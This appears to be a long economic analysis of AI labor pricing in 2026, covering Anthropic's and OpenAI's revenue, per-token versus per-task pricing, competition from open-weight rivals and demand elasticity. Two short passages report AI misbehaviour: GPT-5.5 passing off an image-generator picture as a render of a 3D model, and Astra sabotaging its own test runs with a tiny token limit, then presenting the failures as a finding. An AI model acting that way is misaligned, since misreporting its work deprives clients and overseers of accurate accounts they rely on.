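The US government's action against Anthropic in June does not explain it either. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which did not return until July 1. Nearly all of this period fell in the second quarter, when Anthropic grew fastest. Anthropic had released the models only three days before the order, so it had few sales of them to lose, and customers could keep using its older models. The withdrawal may have cost Anthropic a few hundred million dollars in new business, too little to notice in a quarterly total of $11.6 billion.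 Any customers who waited until July would have raised third-quarter revenue.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to competition and Anthropic's own products. Users disliked several of its Opus models, OpenAI's new Astra model was impressive, and Fable had problems with how it retained customers' data. Demand may also dip in the summer. Anthropic says it has lacked the compute to meet all the demand for its models, so some of the slowdown could be due to a shortage of chips rather than weak demand.

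Anthropic's run rate grew by at least 12 percent a month between May and the end of July, by about 4 or 5 percent a month in August and September, and by 14 percent in October. The October figure fits Mowshowitz's prediction that growth would pick up in the fourth quarter. It also followed the September 22 release of Opus 5.5, a better-received model. But a month is a short time, and a few large customers could have caused part of the increase, since the five largest brought in about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year.

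Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it expects its growth rate "to decline over time" and that run-rate growth could fall sharply. This is weak evidence about the next few quarters, because companies that sell shares have legal reasons to warn investors about whatever might go wrong, and a company that has just grown twelvefold in a year can hardly expect to repeat that.

OpenAI did worse in the autumn. According to Landymore, people inside the company told the Wall Street Journal that its run rate had stalled because customers were not spending more. They attributed this largely to the poor reception of a new model, GPT-6.2. Google and Amazon also released new models around the end of November, and Forlini reports that Google's was already taking market share.

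The two labs' combined recognized revenue grew about 75 percent in the second quarter and 48 percent in the third. Their combined run rate then rose from about $121 billion at the end of September to $131 billion at the end of October, with all of the increase coming from Anthropic. That was still 4.4 times the run rate at the start of the year. Even with no growth in November and December, 2026 would nearly match the 4.7-fold growth of 2025, from a much larger base.

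## What can a company charge for an AI worker?

A seller of AI labor can charge by the token, by subscription, for each finished task, or for a whole job. AI workers fail often, and each method divides the cost of failure differently between buyer and seller.

### Who pays when the work fails

A customer who buys by the token pays for everything the model reads and writes, whether or not the result is usable. OpenAI charges separate rates for input, stored input and output tokens. An agent that spends an hour on the wrong approach costs as much as one that succeeds, and the customer must then pay for another attempt. The customer also bears the risk that a job needs far more tokens than expected.

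A subscription moves some of this risk to the lab, which loses money if a subscriber's agent uses more computing power than the fee covers. Anthropic's Pro plan costs $20 a month and its Max plan starts at $100, according to a price guide from IntuitionLabs (2025), last updated in October 2026. Labs limit their losses with usage caps, especially on their most expensive models. Anthropic lets Max subscribers spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable, its most capable line of models, while Pro subscribers have to buy credits to use it.

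A seller who charges only for completed tasks pays for the failed attempts. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the seller spends c/p on average for each success. If an agent costs $1 per attempt and succeeds half the time, the seller must charge at least $2 per completed task to break even. Buyer and seller also have to agree on what counts as complete, which is easier for a password reset than for a legal memo.

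Some sellers charge per task without promising success. eesel's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026* (2026) advertises customer-service agents from $299 a month for 500 tickets or chats, or about 60 cents each, including the cost of the model. eesel loses money if a ticket takes too many tokens, but the customer presumably still pays for a bad answer, because the plan is priced by the number of tickets.

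A lab could also charge a flat fee for an agent that takes over a whole job. The employer would then bear the risk of poor work, much as it does with an employee, but could cancel the agent more quickly. If the fee were instead a share of the salary saved, the lab would earn nothing until the employer eliminated the job, so its income would depend on how well the employer reorganized the work as well as on how good the agent was.

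### List prices and the premium for the best model

FutureSearch put the price of Anthropic's top tier at $50 per million output tokens. That was correct for Fable 5.1, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the newer model at $40. The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens, taken from that page, Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

| Model | New input | Stored input | Output |
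|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.20 | $10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 |

Stored input is text the lab has kept from an earlier call so that the model does not have to process it again.

Each lab's best model costs at least twice as much per output token as its everyday model. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much as Opus 5.5, and Astra costs four times as much as Sol. Before the November releases, Fable cost 2.5 times as much as Opus, and Astra cost five times as much as Sol. The two companies now charge the same for new input and output on their best models, which suggests that each is watching the other's prices.

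Top-tier prices have not risen with capability. In 2025 Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. It cut the price of the Opus line to $25 with Opus 4.5, then introduced a more expensive tier. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 at $50, less than half the price of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model with restricted access. Fable 5.2 is far more capable than Opus 4 and, at $40, costs about half as much.

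Customers pay extra for speed as well as for quality. OpenAI charges half the standard price for some work that can wait, twice for fast responses and three times for its fastest service. In March 2027 the price of the fastest service rises to six times the standard price. Output from the same Astra model will then cost between $20 and $240 per million tokens, depending on how soon the customer wants it.

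A model with a higher price per token can cost less per task if it needs fewer tokens. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on programming tasks in Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 each succeeded in 58 of 63 runs. The full set cost $75 with Fable 5.1 and $120 with Opus 5, although Fable 5.1 cost twice as much per token.

On office work, the more expensive model did cost more per correct task. The testing firm Signal65 found that a correct task cost $2.44 with Fable 5.1, $1.35 with Opus 5 and 52 cents with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model running on rented hardware. Fable 5.1 performed best in all five job roles tested. Signal65 describes the premium as the price of avoiding the last seven failures per hundred, so its value depends on how much damage a failure does.

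Customers can also raise the price of a task by telling a model to think for longer. CloudZero, which sells software for managing cloud costs, reports that a task at maximum effort costs about twice as much with Fable 5.2 as with Fable 5.1, despite the 20 percent cut in the price of tokens.

Many buyers have little reason to pay for the best model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, recommends Fable 5.2 for hard, complex or long tasks but judges that it is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that many tasks cannot justify Fable 5.2's price. They built their benchmark around fields such as chip design, finance and biology, where they expect the best models to have the most impact. If these assessments are right, the company with the best model can charge a premium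 in only part of the labor market, though that part includes some very well-paid work.

### A year of AI labor compared with a salary

Suppose an agent writes 10 million output tokens a day for 250 days a year. Its output would have cost $125,000 a year at the old top price of $50 per million tokens. It costs $100,000 with Fable 5.2 and $50,000 with Opus 5.5.

Input adds to the cost, because agents read much more than they write. Each call to the model includes a record of the agent's work so far. Suppose an agent reads 20 tokens for every one it writes, and 90 percent of what it reads is stored text. Storing new text adds 25 percent to its ordinary input price. Input then costs about $59,000 a year with Fable 5.2 and $34,000 with Opus 5.5. Without storage, Fable's input would cost $400,000.

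Someone also has to assign the work and check it. Suppose an employee who costs $150,000 a year spends a fifth of their time on this and has to throw away a fifth of what the agent produces.

| Yearly cost | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | $100,000 | $50,000 |
| Input tokens | $59,000 | $34,000 |
| Supervision | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Total | $189,000 | $114,000 |
| Total divided by the 80% of work that is usable | $236,000 | $143,000 |

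If the agent's daily output, before any waste, equals that of one $150,000 employee, Fable 5.2 is much too expensive and Opus 5.5 saves almost nothing. But one agent would have to produce about 350 tokens a second to write 10 million tokens, or about 7.5 million words, in an eight-hour day, so the example probably involves a team of agents working in parallel. If the team does the work of five employees, even Fable 5.2 is cheap, though one person could hardly check all of it in a fifth of their working time.

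Anthropic's own example, a one-hour coding session, uses far fewer tokens. The agent reads 50,000 tokens and writes 15,000, and running it adds a charge of 8 cents an hour. At Fable 5.2's prices, the session costs $1.08, or $2,160 for a working year of 2,000 hours. Opus 5.5 would cost $1,160 for the same year. An agent that works without pause would probably use more tokens than this, but the gap between $2,160 and $159,000 shows that the list price alone is a poor guide to the cost of an AI worker.

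For light users like these, with $30,000 a year of supervision, tokens make up only 7 percent of the cost of running Fable 5.2. If it makes few enough mistakes to halve the supervision, the user saves $15,000 a year, far more than the extra $1,000 it costs compared with Opus 5.5. The heavy user in the table pays $75,000 more for Fable 5.2, so the work would have to improve much more to justify the price.

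### How close is the product to a human worker?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects to a professional standard. Its 240 projects, mostly from workers on the freelance platform Upwork, include product animations, architectural plans, games, music and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, any files needed for the work and the finished product a professional delivered.

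An agent receives the brief and files, then submits its own version. Three people compare it with the professional's work and decide, by majority vote, whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private so that developers cannot train their models on them.

The projects took professionals 28.9 hours on average and cost $633, or about $22 an hour. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

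In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5 percent of the projects. These were cheaper than average and made up only 1.2 percent of the total value. Judges found poor quality in 46 percent of all the agents' submissions and missing parts in 36 percent. Some agents delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by mid-2026. In Anthropic's November figures, GPT-6 Astra was at 20.8 percent, Opus 5.5 at 21.3 percent and Fable 5.2 at 41.3 percent.

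Part of the rise since 2025 came from better testing conditions. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the original tests gave agents only an hour and little relevant software. By mid-2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticized their drafts. But the models have clearly improved too. Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 percent even after the testers had extended the time limit and added software, and Fable 5.2 scored more than twice as high as Fable 5.1, which came out two months earlier.

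These scores give a rough limit on what a client should pay for an AI's attempt. Suppose the client tries an AI first and hires a freelancer for $633 if the AI fails. If the AI succeeds with probability p, the attempt saves p × $633 on average, so the client should pay at most that amount minus the cost of checking the result.

| Model | Automation rate | Most an attempt is worth on a $633 project |
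|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% | $16 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 |
| Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | $135 |
| Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $261 |

The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project. A client who spent the full amount would have lost money on average. At the same cost per attempt, Fable 5.2 would save a client $111 on an average-priced project, but the client would lose money on a $200 project, where an attempt is worth only $83. The calculation suggests that a client with a $633 project should be willing to pay up to about $126 more for an attempt by Fable 5.2 than for one by Opus 5.5.

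These limits are too high if Fable 5.2, like Manus, succeeds mainly on cheaper projects, and too low for a client who can tell in advance which projects suit an AI. In the 2025 tests, agents did best at audio editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts.

The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. Models can do some work in minutes that would take a person hours, such as digital art, but they still fail at some jobs that people do quickly, such as transcribing music. A seller who charges per project could therefore earn far more from long projects without a higher risk of failure.

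Checking the work can be expensive as well. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture was supposed to come from a 3D model, but GPT-5.5 had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and misshapen. A client would have to open and inspect the 3D file to notice. Clients can't safely leave checking to another AI for now, because an automated judge built by the Center for AI Safety overestimated the success rates of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 by a factor of two to three.

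The index also leaves out much of what employees do. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require teamwork or conversation with the client, as well as back-end programming, which produces the parts of software that users do not see, because judges could not easily inspect it in a web browser. A score of 41.3 percent may therefore understate how useful the model is to programmers, who are among the labs' best customers. Brand and Burnham expect that even models with very high scores would mostly change how people work, because real jobs are less self-contained than these projects. People would spend more time planning, delegating and checking, in their view.

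Tests on ordinary office work support this. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks that Epoch AI staff do regularly and graded the results by the standards they apply to employees. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65 percent of the requirements on average, but all of this work would have needed revision or been unusable. In a pilot experiment, Astra set a token limit so low that 22 percent of runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

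In November, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the six met the standard for an employee. However, Epoch AI has partly automated one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually gets them right on the first try. The step from nearly acceptable to acceptable work may be worth more to an employer than all the earlier progress, because it removes most of the need for checking.

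### What buyers have been willing to pay

Many companies already spend as much on AI as they would on a team of employees. Using Anthropic's prospectus, FutureSearch counts more than 11,900 customers that pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, up from 950 a year earlier. More than 1,900 pay at least $1 million, and about 250 pay over $10 million. These totals do not measure what companies will pay for one AI worker, because a large company's $1 million may cover AI use by thousands of employees.

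Employers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan spend less than $75 a month on average for each user who does not use Claude Code. They spend about 20 times as much, nearly $1,500 a month, on each of the top 5 percent of Claude Code users. That is about $18,000 a year, which adds substantially to the cost of a programmer but is far less than a salary.

Usage inside the labs is much higher. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. This is weaker evidence of willingness to pay, since OpenAI does not pay list prices for its own models. But this usage takes up computing power that OpenAI could use for customers or training, so it evidently considers the work valuable.

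The Information reported in March 2025 that OpenAI had discussed charging monthly prices for agents, much like salaries: $2,000 for one that assists well-paid professionals, $10,000 for a software developer and $20,000 for a researcher with PhD-level skills. OpenAI's price list for developers in November 2026 includes no such agents, and the company charges for its best general models by the token. Paying by the token can still cost as much. An agent that writes 10 million tokens a day with Fable 5.2 costs about $13,000 a month, not counting supervision, which is more than OpenAI had considered charging for a software developer agent.

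## Can the leader keep its margin against near-equal rivals?

An AI worker's value to its employer sets the price only if nobody else sells a similar one. Otherwise the price also depends on what rivals charge and how much worse their AI workers are.

### Identical products

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand proposed the simplest model of price competition in 1883. Two companies sell the same product, either can serve the whole market, and customers buy from whichever is cheaper. Suppose two labs sell identical agents that cost $10 an hour to run, and both charge $50. Either lab can win every customer by charging $49. The other then charges $48, and so on until the price reaches $10. Two sellers are enough to eliminate the margin, even if the agent's work is worth $100 an hour. If one lab can run the agent for $6 and its rival still needs $10, the first lab can charge just under $10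 and keep nearly $4.

Open-weight models come closest to this case, because any company with enough hardware can sell the same one. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models. The number of companies running models for OpenRouter's customers rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and more than 20 of them sold some of the same models. Yet sellers often charged widely different prices for the same model, and a seller that cut its price by 1 percent gained only about 1.1 percent more usage. In Bertrand's theory, the cheapest seller would have taken every customer. Competition is weaker than that even for identical models, because sellers differ in speed and have limited capacity, and OpenRouter's software often chooses the seller for the customer.

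### When the leader's agent is better

A lab with a better agent can charge more than its rival, up to a limit:

leader's highest price = rival's lowest viable price + (value of leader's agent − value of rival's agent)

Suppose the leader's agent produces $100 of value an hour and the rival's produces $80, and the rival can sell for as little as $10 an hour. A customer who hires the rival's agent at that price gains $70 an hour. To win that customer, the leader must offer at least the same gain, so it can charge at most $30. If the leader's costs are also $10, its margin is $20, which equals the difference in value between the two agents.

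| Change to the example | Leader's highest price |
|---|---|
| None | $30 |
| The rival's agent improves to $95 | $15 |
| The rival's lowest price falls to $2 | $22 |
| Both agents become $100 more valuable | $30 |
| Both agents become twice as valuable | $50 |
| The rival's agent cannot do the job | $100 |

So if rivals improve as much as the leader does, AI labor could become far more valuable without making the leader any richer. In the last row, the leader competes only with a person. If a person could do the same work for $60 an hour, the leader could charge only $60.

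The difference in value also varies between customers. Suppose the better agent is worth an extra $60 an hour to 20 customers and an extra $20 to another 80. If the leader charges everyone $30, it sells to all 100 and earns $2,000 an hour after costs. If it charges $70, it keeps only the first 20 and earns $1,200. It would earn $2,800 if it could charge each group its maximum, which is a good reason to sell several models at different prices. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* applies similar reasoning to a lab facing a cheap open-weight rival. Customers who gain little from AI switch to the rival, those who gain most stay, and the lab does best by cutting prices for the customers in between.

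### When rivals have sold out

Bertrand's argument fails if the cheaper seller cannot serve everyone. A customer the rival turns away cannot buy at the rival's price, so the leader could charge that customer up to $100. But a rival with more customers than it can serve would raise its own price too. If it can charge $40, the most the leader can charge rises to $60. With costs of $10 each, the leader's margin rises from $20 to $50 an hour, and the rival's rises from nothing to $30.

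A shortage therefore raises both companies' margins but weakens the leader's advantage. Before the shortage, only the leader had money left over for new chips. During the shortage, the rival earns 60 percent as much per agent as the leader.

The economists David Kreps and José Scheinkman showed in 1983 that prices can stay above cost even without an unexpected shortage. In their model, two sellers of the same product first decide how much capacity to build and then compete on price. Suppose the sellers are two AI labs, and customers would hire 100 million agents if they were free and one million fewer for each dollar added to the hourly price. Capacity costs $10 an hour per agent, and running the agents costs nothing more. Each lab then builds enough capacity for 30 million agents, and both charge $40 an hour.

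At that price, customers want exactly the 60 million agents available. A lab would attract customers it could not serve if it charged less, and would lose too many sales if it charged more. Neither lab wants to build more, because extra agents would lower the price of all the agents it already sells. If each had built enough capacity for 100 million agents, they would have undercut each other until the price was zero and lost everything they had spent on chips. The exact result depends on which customers the cheaper seller serves first.

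The model fits AI fairly well because labs must commit to chips long before they sell the work. Compute was scarce in 2026. Its rental price had historically fallen by about 30 percent a year, but Todd reported that it had just risen 30 percent in four months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes estimates by Emberson and Sevilla that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. If scarcity lets a lab charge higher prices, but the lab rents its chips by the hour, it may have to pay much of the extra revenue to the chips' owner.

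Labs also differ from Kreps and Scheinkman's sellers because they can use spare chips for research. They may build more capacity than they would for customers alone, and could sell the extra if research became less important. But as long as the research is valuable, a lab has no reason to sell an hour of computing for less than that hour is worth in developing its next model.

### The price of last year's abilities

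Once several companies can supply a given level of ability, its price falls very fast. Epoch AI reported in March 2025 that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions had fallen 40-fold a year. For other scores on the six benchmarks it studied, the price fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, though the fastest falls were too recent for Epoch AI to know whether they would continue.

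Demirer and colleagues, using data through December 2025, found that the price of a model in GPT-4's class had fallen by a factor of 1,000 in two years, equivalent to halving every two and a half months. But estimates depend heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on two sets of mathematics problems. The cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set and only 3.2-fold on the other, which has harder competition questions. These figures may also overstate the fall for real work, because a cheap model can match an older one on a well-known test without being as useful in an office.

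Prices within a given tier of models have fallen much more slowly, because the models keep improving. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices fell 47 percent a year in the cheapest tier and 36 percent a year in the middle one, halving every 1.1 and 1.55 years respectively. The average price that OpenRouter's customers paid per token hardly changed during 2025, because many switched to better models instead of paying less.

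The labs mostly do not cut a model's price once it is on sale. In Demirer and colleagues' data, weighted by usage, closed models changed price in 0.9 percent of weeks, compared with 10.5 percent for open-weight models. Anthropic also introduced Claude 4 Sonnet at almost the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A lab can keep its prices steady only if it keeps releasing better models. If it stopped for a year, other companies would be selling the same abilities for a small fraction of its price.

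### How far behind are the rivals?

OpenAI's early leads lasted much longer than recent ones. According to Demirer and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each held the top score on a combined index of benchmarks for about a year. Other labs began to take the lead around April 2024. Since then, the leader has changed more often, and new leaders have beaten the previous top score by smaller margins.

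The size of the lead also depends on the kind of work. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 was far ahead of GPT-6 Astra on freelance projects, while Anthropic's previous model had only matched Astra on Epoch AI's office tasks. A lab could therefore charge a large premium for one kind of work and almost none for another.

Open-weight models matter more for the lowest price because anyone can sell them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several measurements of how far they trail the best closed models. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, some of which developers cannot see in advance.

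| Measurement | Lag behind the best closed models |
|---|---|
| General abilities, October 2025 (Epoch AI) | 3 months |
| General abilities, May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, July 2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| Public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
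| Private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that public ones overstate the abilities of open-weight models, perhaps because their developers train on similar questions. Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models. Epoch AI has found that since 2023, Chinese models have taken an average of seven months to catch up with American ones, with a range of four to 14 months.

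A seven-month lag can mean a small or a large difference in value. The four-month lag that Epoch AI reported in May 2026 was about as large as the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released only 3.4 months earlier. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index used, while Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

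If AI progress sped up during takeoff, the same lag in months would mean a larger difference in ability. The leader could then charge a higher premium, unless its rivals also sped up and closed the gap in less time. Fable 5.2's improvement on the freelance projects shows that even a short lag can already matter a great deal for difficult work.

Customers can make up for a weaker model by running it several times when the work is easy to check. *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026) repeats figures from Fortune showing that a million tokens of output in July 2026 cost $50 from Fable and about 87 cents from DeepSeek's V4-Pro. A customer could make 57 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one attempt of the same length with Fable. If each attempt had a one in five chance of success, independent of the others, ten attempts would produce at least one success 89 percent of the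 time. Repeated attempts do not help when the model always fails for the same reason, or when a person has to check every answer.

Selling access to a model can help rivals catch up, because they can train their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of doing this through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude. A lab could make distillation harder by restricting its best model to a few trusted customers, but it would then give up much of the revenue that was supposed to pay for its lead.

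### How readily do customers switch?

Customers adopt new models quickly but do not always leave their old supplier. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, examined three model releases on OpenRouter in early 2025. Use of each new model jumped, then settled within a few weeks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, most of its users came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and rival labs' models lost little. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, seemed to attract new work instead of taking it from other models.

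Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept its users even though Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less ($1.25 per million input tokens, compared with $3) and scored higher on a coding benchmark (73 percent, compared with 60). Fradkin suggested that Claude might have strengths the benchmark didn't measure, or that its brand and its fit with coding tools kept customers loyal. In either case, Anthropic could charge more than the benchmark scores would suggest.

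The later study by Demirer and colleagues found much more movement over a full year. Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI each had the largest share of OpenRouter usage at some point in 2025. The ten most popular models in December accounted for about 60 percent of usage, and none had existed in February. Price alone did not determine which models people used. Open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed models with similar scores. Their share of tokens rose from 25 percent in January to 45 percent in August, but fell back to 25 percent by December.

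In December 2025, about 90 percent of tokens came from models that scored 0.6 or less on an index where the best scored above 0.7, so most work did not go to the best models. Programmers used more capable models than translators did, and no model was the most popular for every purpose.

Firms on Microsoft's Azure cloud service mixed models less. The share using more than one in a given month rose from about 25 percent to 50 percent between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of these firms still did over 90 percent of their work with one model. Demirer and colleagues think the firms were mainly experimenting. But nearly all the widely used models on Azure came from OpenAI, so a firm with two models often had only one supplier. The figures are therefore little evidence of whether firms would leave a lab.

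Evidence suggests that price had begun to matter more by 2026. Every week from early February to July that year, Chinese models handled over 30 percent of the tokens that US companies bought through OpenRouter, and the share peaked at 46 percent. It had been 4.5 percent in the first half of 2025. 凤凰网's *扛不住了，从4.5%到46%，美企正在悄悄倒向中国AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of CNBC's reporting, gives these figures and reports that Chinese open-weight models cost 60 to 90 percent less than Anthropic's and OpenAI's models.

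The American labs lost a much smaller share of spending than of tokens. Chinese models had 46 percent of tokens in the peak week, but they would have brought in only 8 to 25 percent of the money if the other 54 percent sold at Anthropic's and OpenAI's prices. OpenRouter's customers are also unusually likely to switch, because the marketplace exists to make switching easy.

Some large companies are also moving work to open-weight models. The telecommunications company AT&T runs about 40 percent of its AI work on them and aims for 70 percent within a year, according to a Financial Times report retold in 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026). AT&T uses 45 billion tokens a day, so cutting the average price of a million tokens by $1 would save it about $16 million a year. The dating company Tinder began moving work to open-weight models after its projected yearly AI bill grew from $1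 million to $10 million in six months. Its chief technology officer considers today's frontier models good enough for about 90 percent of its tasks. Tinder will have little reason to pay more for a better model on those tasks, and cheaper models may soon be able to do them.

AT&T may not be typical of large companies. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, Kulp (2026) found that open-weight models were still far from the norm in business as of August. An executive at the consulting firm PwC said that clients were very interested but that he had not seen them use the models at scale.

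Many customers use the leader's model only for the hardest part of a job. Cursor, which makes programming tools, priced two ways of building a web browser from scratch. Using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for everything cost a little over $10,000, while splitting the work between Cursor's own model and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 cost $1,339. Anthropic could charge a high price for its share of such a project and still earn far less than if it had done all the work. Cursor has an interest in this result, since it sells the cheaper model.

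### Could integration, reliability and trust protect the leader?

A company that has built its software around one lab's model has to rewrite instructions, reconnect tools and test everything again before it can switch. It may also have trained its staff to use that lab's products. These costs let the lab charge more than the formula allows, by up to the cost of switching.

At least some customers can switch models easily. Lindy, a startup that sells an AI assistant, began testing DeepSeek's V4 in about April 2026 and had moved all its traffic from Claude by the end of June. Its founder said that DeepSeek matched Anthropic's Sonnet at managing email and calendars for a tenth of the cost, according to 智东西's *OpenAI、Anthropic急了？* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal. Detail, a company that finds software bugs, moved about 90 percent of its work from Claude and Gemini to its own models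 and GLM. Both are young software companies with the skills to make the change. A bank with hundreds of connected systems would take longer, though coding agents may reduce the work.

Reliability is a better defence because it makes the leader's agent more valuable, not just harder to leave. If a failure costs the customer $500, an agent that fails on seven fewer tasks per hundred is worth an extra $35 per task. The extra value is only 35 cents if a failure costs $5. Reliability therefore protects the leader's margin where mistakes are expensive, but only until a rival becomes equally reliable.

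Some customers also distrust Chinese suppliers. On LaunchLemonade, a platform for regulated industries, Claude and ChatGPT still dominated in July 2026, although GLM-5.2 had entered the top five. An open-weight model reduces this problem because an American cloud company, or the customer itself, can run it without sending data to China. Kulp found that such models were more popular in highly regulated industries than elsewhere. Frontier labs face distrust too. An executive at the software company SmartBear told Kulp that open-weight models were attractive partly because they avoided the risk that a lab would launch a competing product.

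*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that most of the competitive pressure falls on sales of the models themselves. Labs may be better protected by the software that coordinates agents, their customers' data and their customer relationships. But the paper warns that a lab could lose its margin on models before it has built these other advantages, and that they may not last either.

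By the autumn of 2026, competition had lowered the leading labs' prices without starting a price war. The Wall Street Journal reported in June that OpenAI was considering large cuts and that Anthropic might follow. Anthropic's price cuts cost it little revenue in the third quarter. Open-weight models were still many times cheaper. The labs could charge much more, which is evidence that customers valued the difference. But compute was scarce, so it is hard to tell how much of the price came from better models and how much from the shortage.

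## Do buyers spend more or less when AI labor gets cheaper?

When the price of AI labor falls, labs take in more money only if customers buy enough extra work to more than make up for the lower price. Price elasticity of demand measures customers' response as the percentage rise in the quantity they buy when the price falls by 1 percent. Because total spending is price times quantity, it rises if customers buy over 1 percent more and falls if they buy less than that.

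If elasticity, e, is the same at every price, multiplying the price by x multiplies total spending by x^(1 − e).

| Elasticity | Spending after the price halves | Spending after the price falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.81x | 0.50x |
| 1.0 | 1x | 1x |
| 1.1 | 1.07x | 1.26x |
| 1.5 | 1.41x | 3.16x |

A company with a fixed AI budget has an elasticity of 1, because it buys twice as much at half the price. Many companies were moving toward fixed budgets in 2026. Michigan Public's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) reports that Uber and Amazon had begun to limit their employees' use of AI after their token bills rose sharply.

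### The Jevons effect

People who expect cheaper AI to bring in more money often point to the history of coal. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the British economist William Stanley Jevons called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to think that using fuel more efficiently means using less of it. If a blast furnace needs less coal per ton of iron, making iron becomes more profitable. Investors build more furnaces, iron gets cheaper and people buy more of it. Total coal use rises if the extra furnaces burn more than the improvement saves. Jevons reported that Scottish ironworks had cut their coal use per ton of iron to less than a third while their total coal use had grown tenfold, which means their iron output must have grown more than thirtyfold.

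Greater efficiency can also create a market where there was none. Thomas Savery's early steam engine wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to run, so there was practically no demand for coal to power it. Engines that needed less coal for the same work spread to mines, factories and waterworks.

Jevons did not apply the argument to household fires, which used about a third of Britain's coal. He thought most of the coal saved there would stay in the ground, presumably because a family wants only so much heat. Even for industry, the Scottish figures do not isolate the effect of efficiency, because railway building was also increasing the demand for iron. In 1936, John Maynard Keynes called Jevons's argument about coal "over-strained and exaggerated", according to *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014).

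Suppose an AI task comes to need half as much compute, and its price halves as a result. Total spending and total compute use will both rise if customers buy more than twice as many tasks as before, and both will fall if they buy fewer than twice as many.

### What buyers do with cheaper AI labor

Cheaper AI labor can lead a company to replace people with AI, buy more of the work it already buys, or start on work that was never worth paying a person to do. Suppose an insurer pays its staff $30 to review each of 1,000 large claims and pays small claims without reviewing them.

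| Price of an AI review | Reviews that replace staff | Second reviews of large claims | Reviews of small claims | Total spending on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| $25.00 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | $25,000 |
| $12.50 | 1,000 | 400 | 0 | $17,500 |
| $6.25 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | $37,500 |
| $3.13 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | $21,900 |

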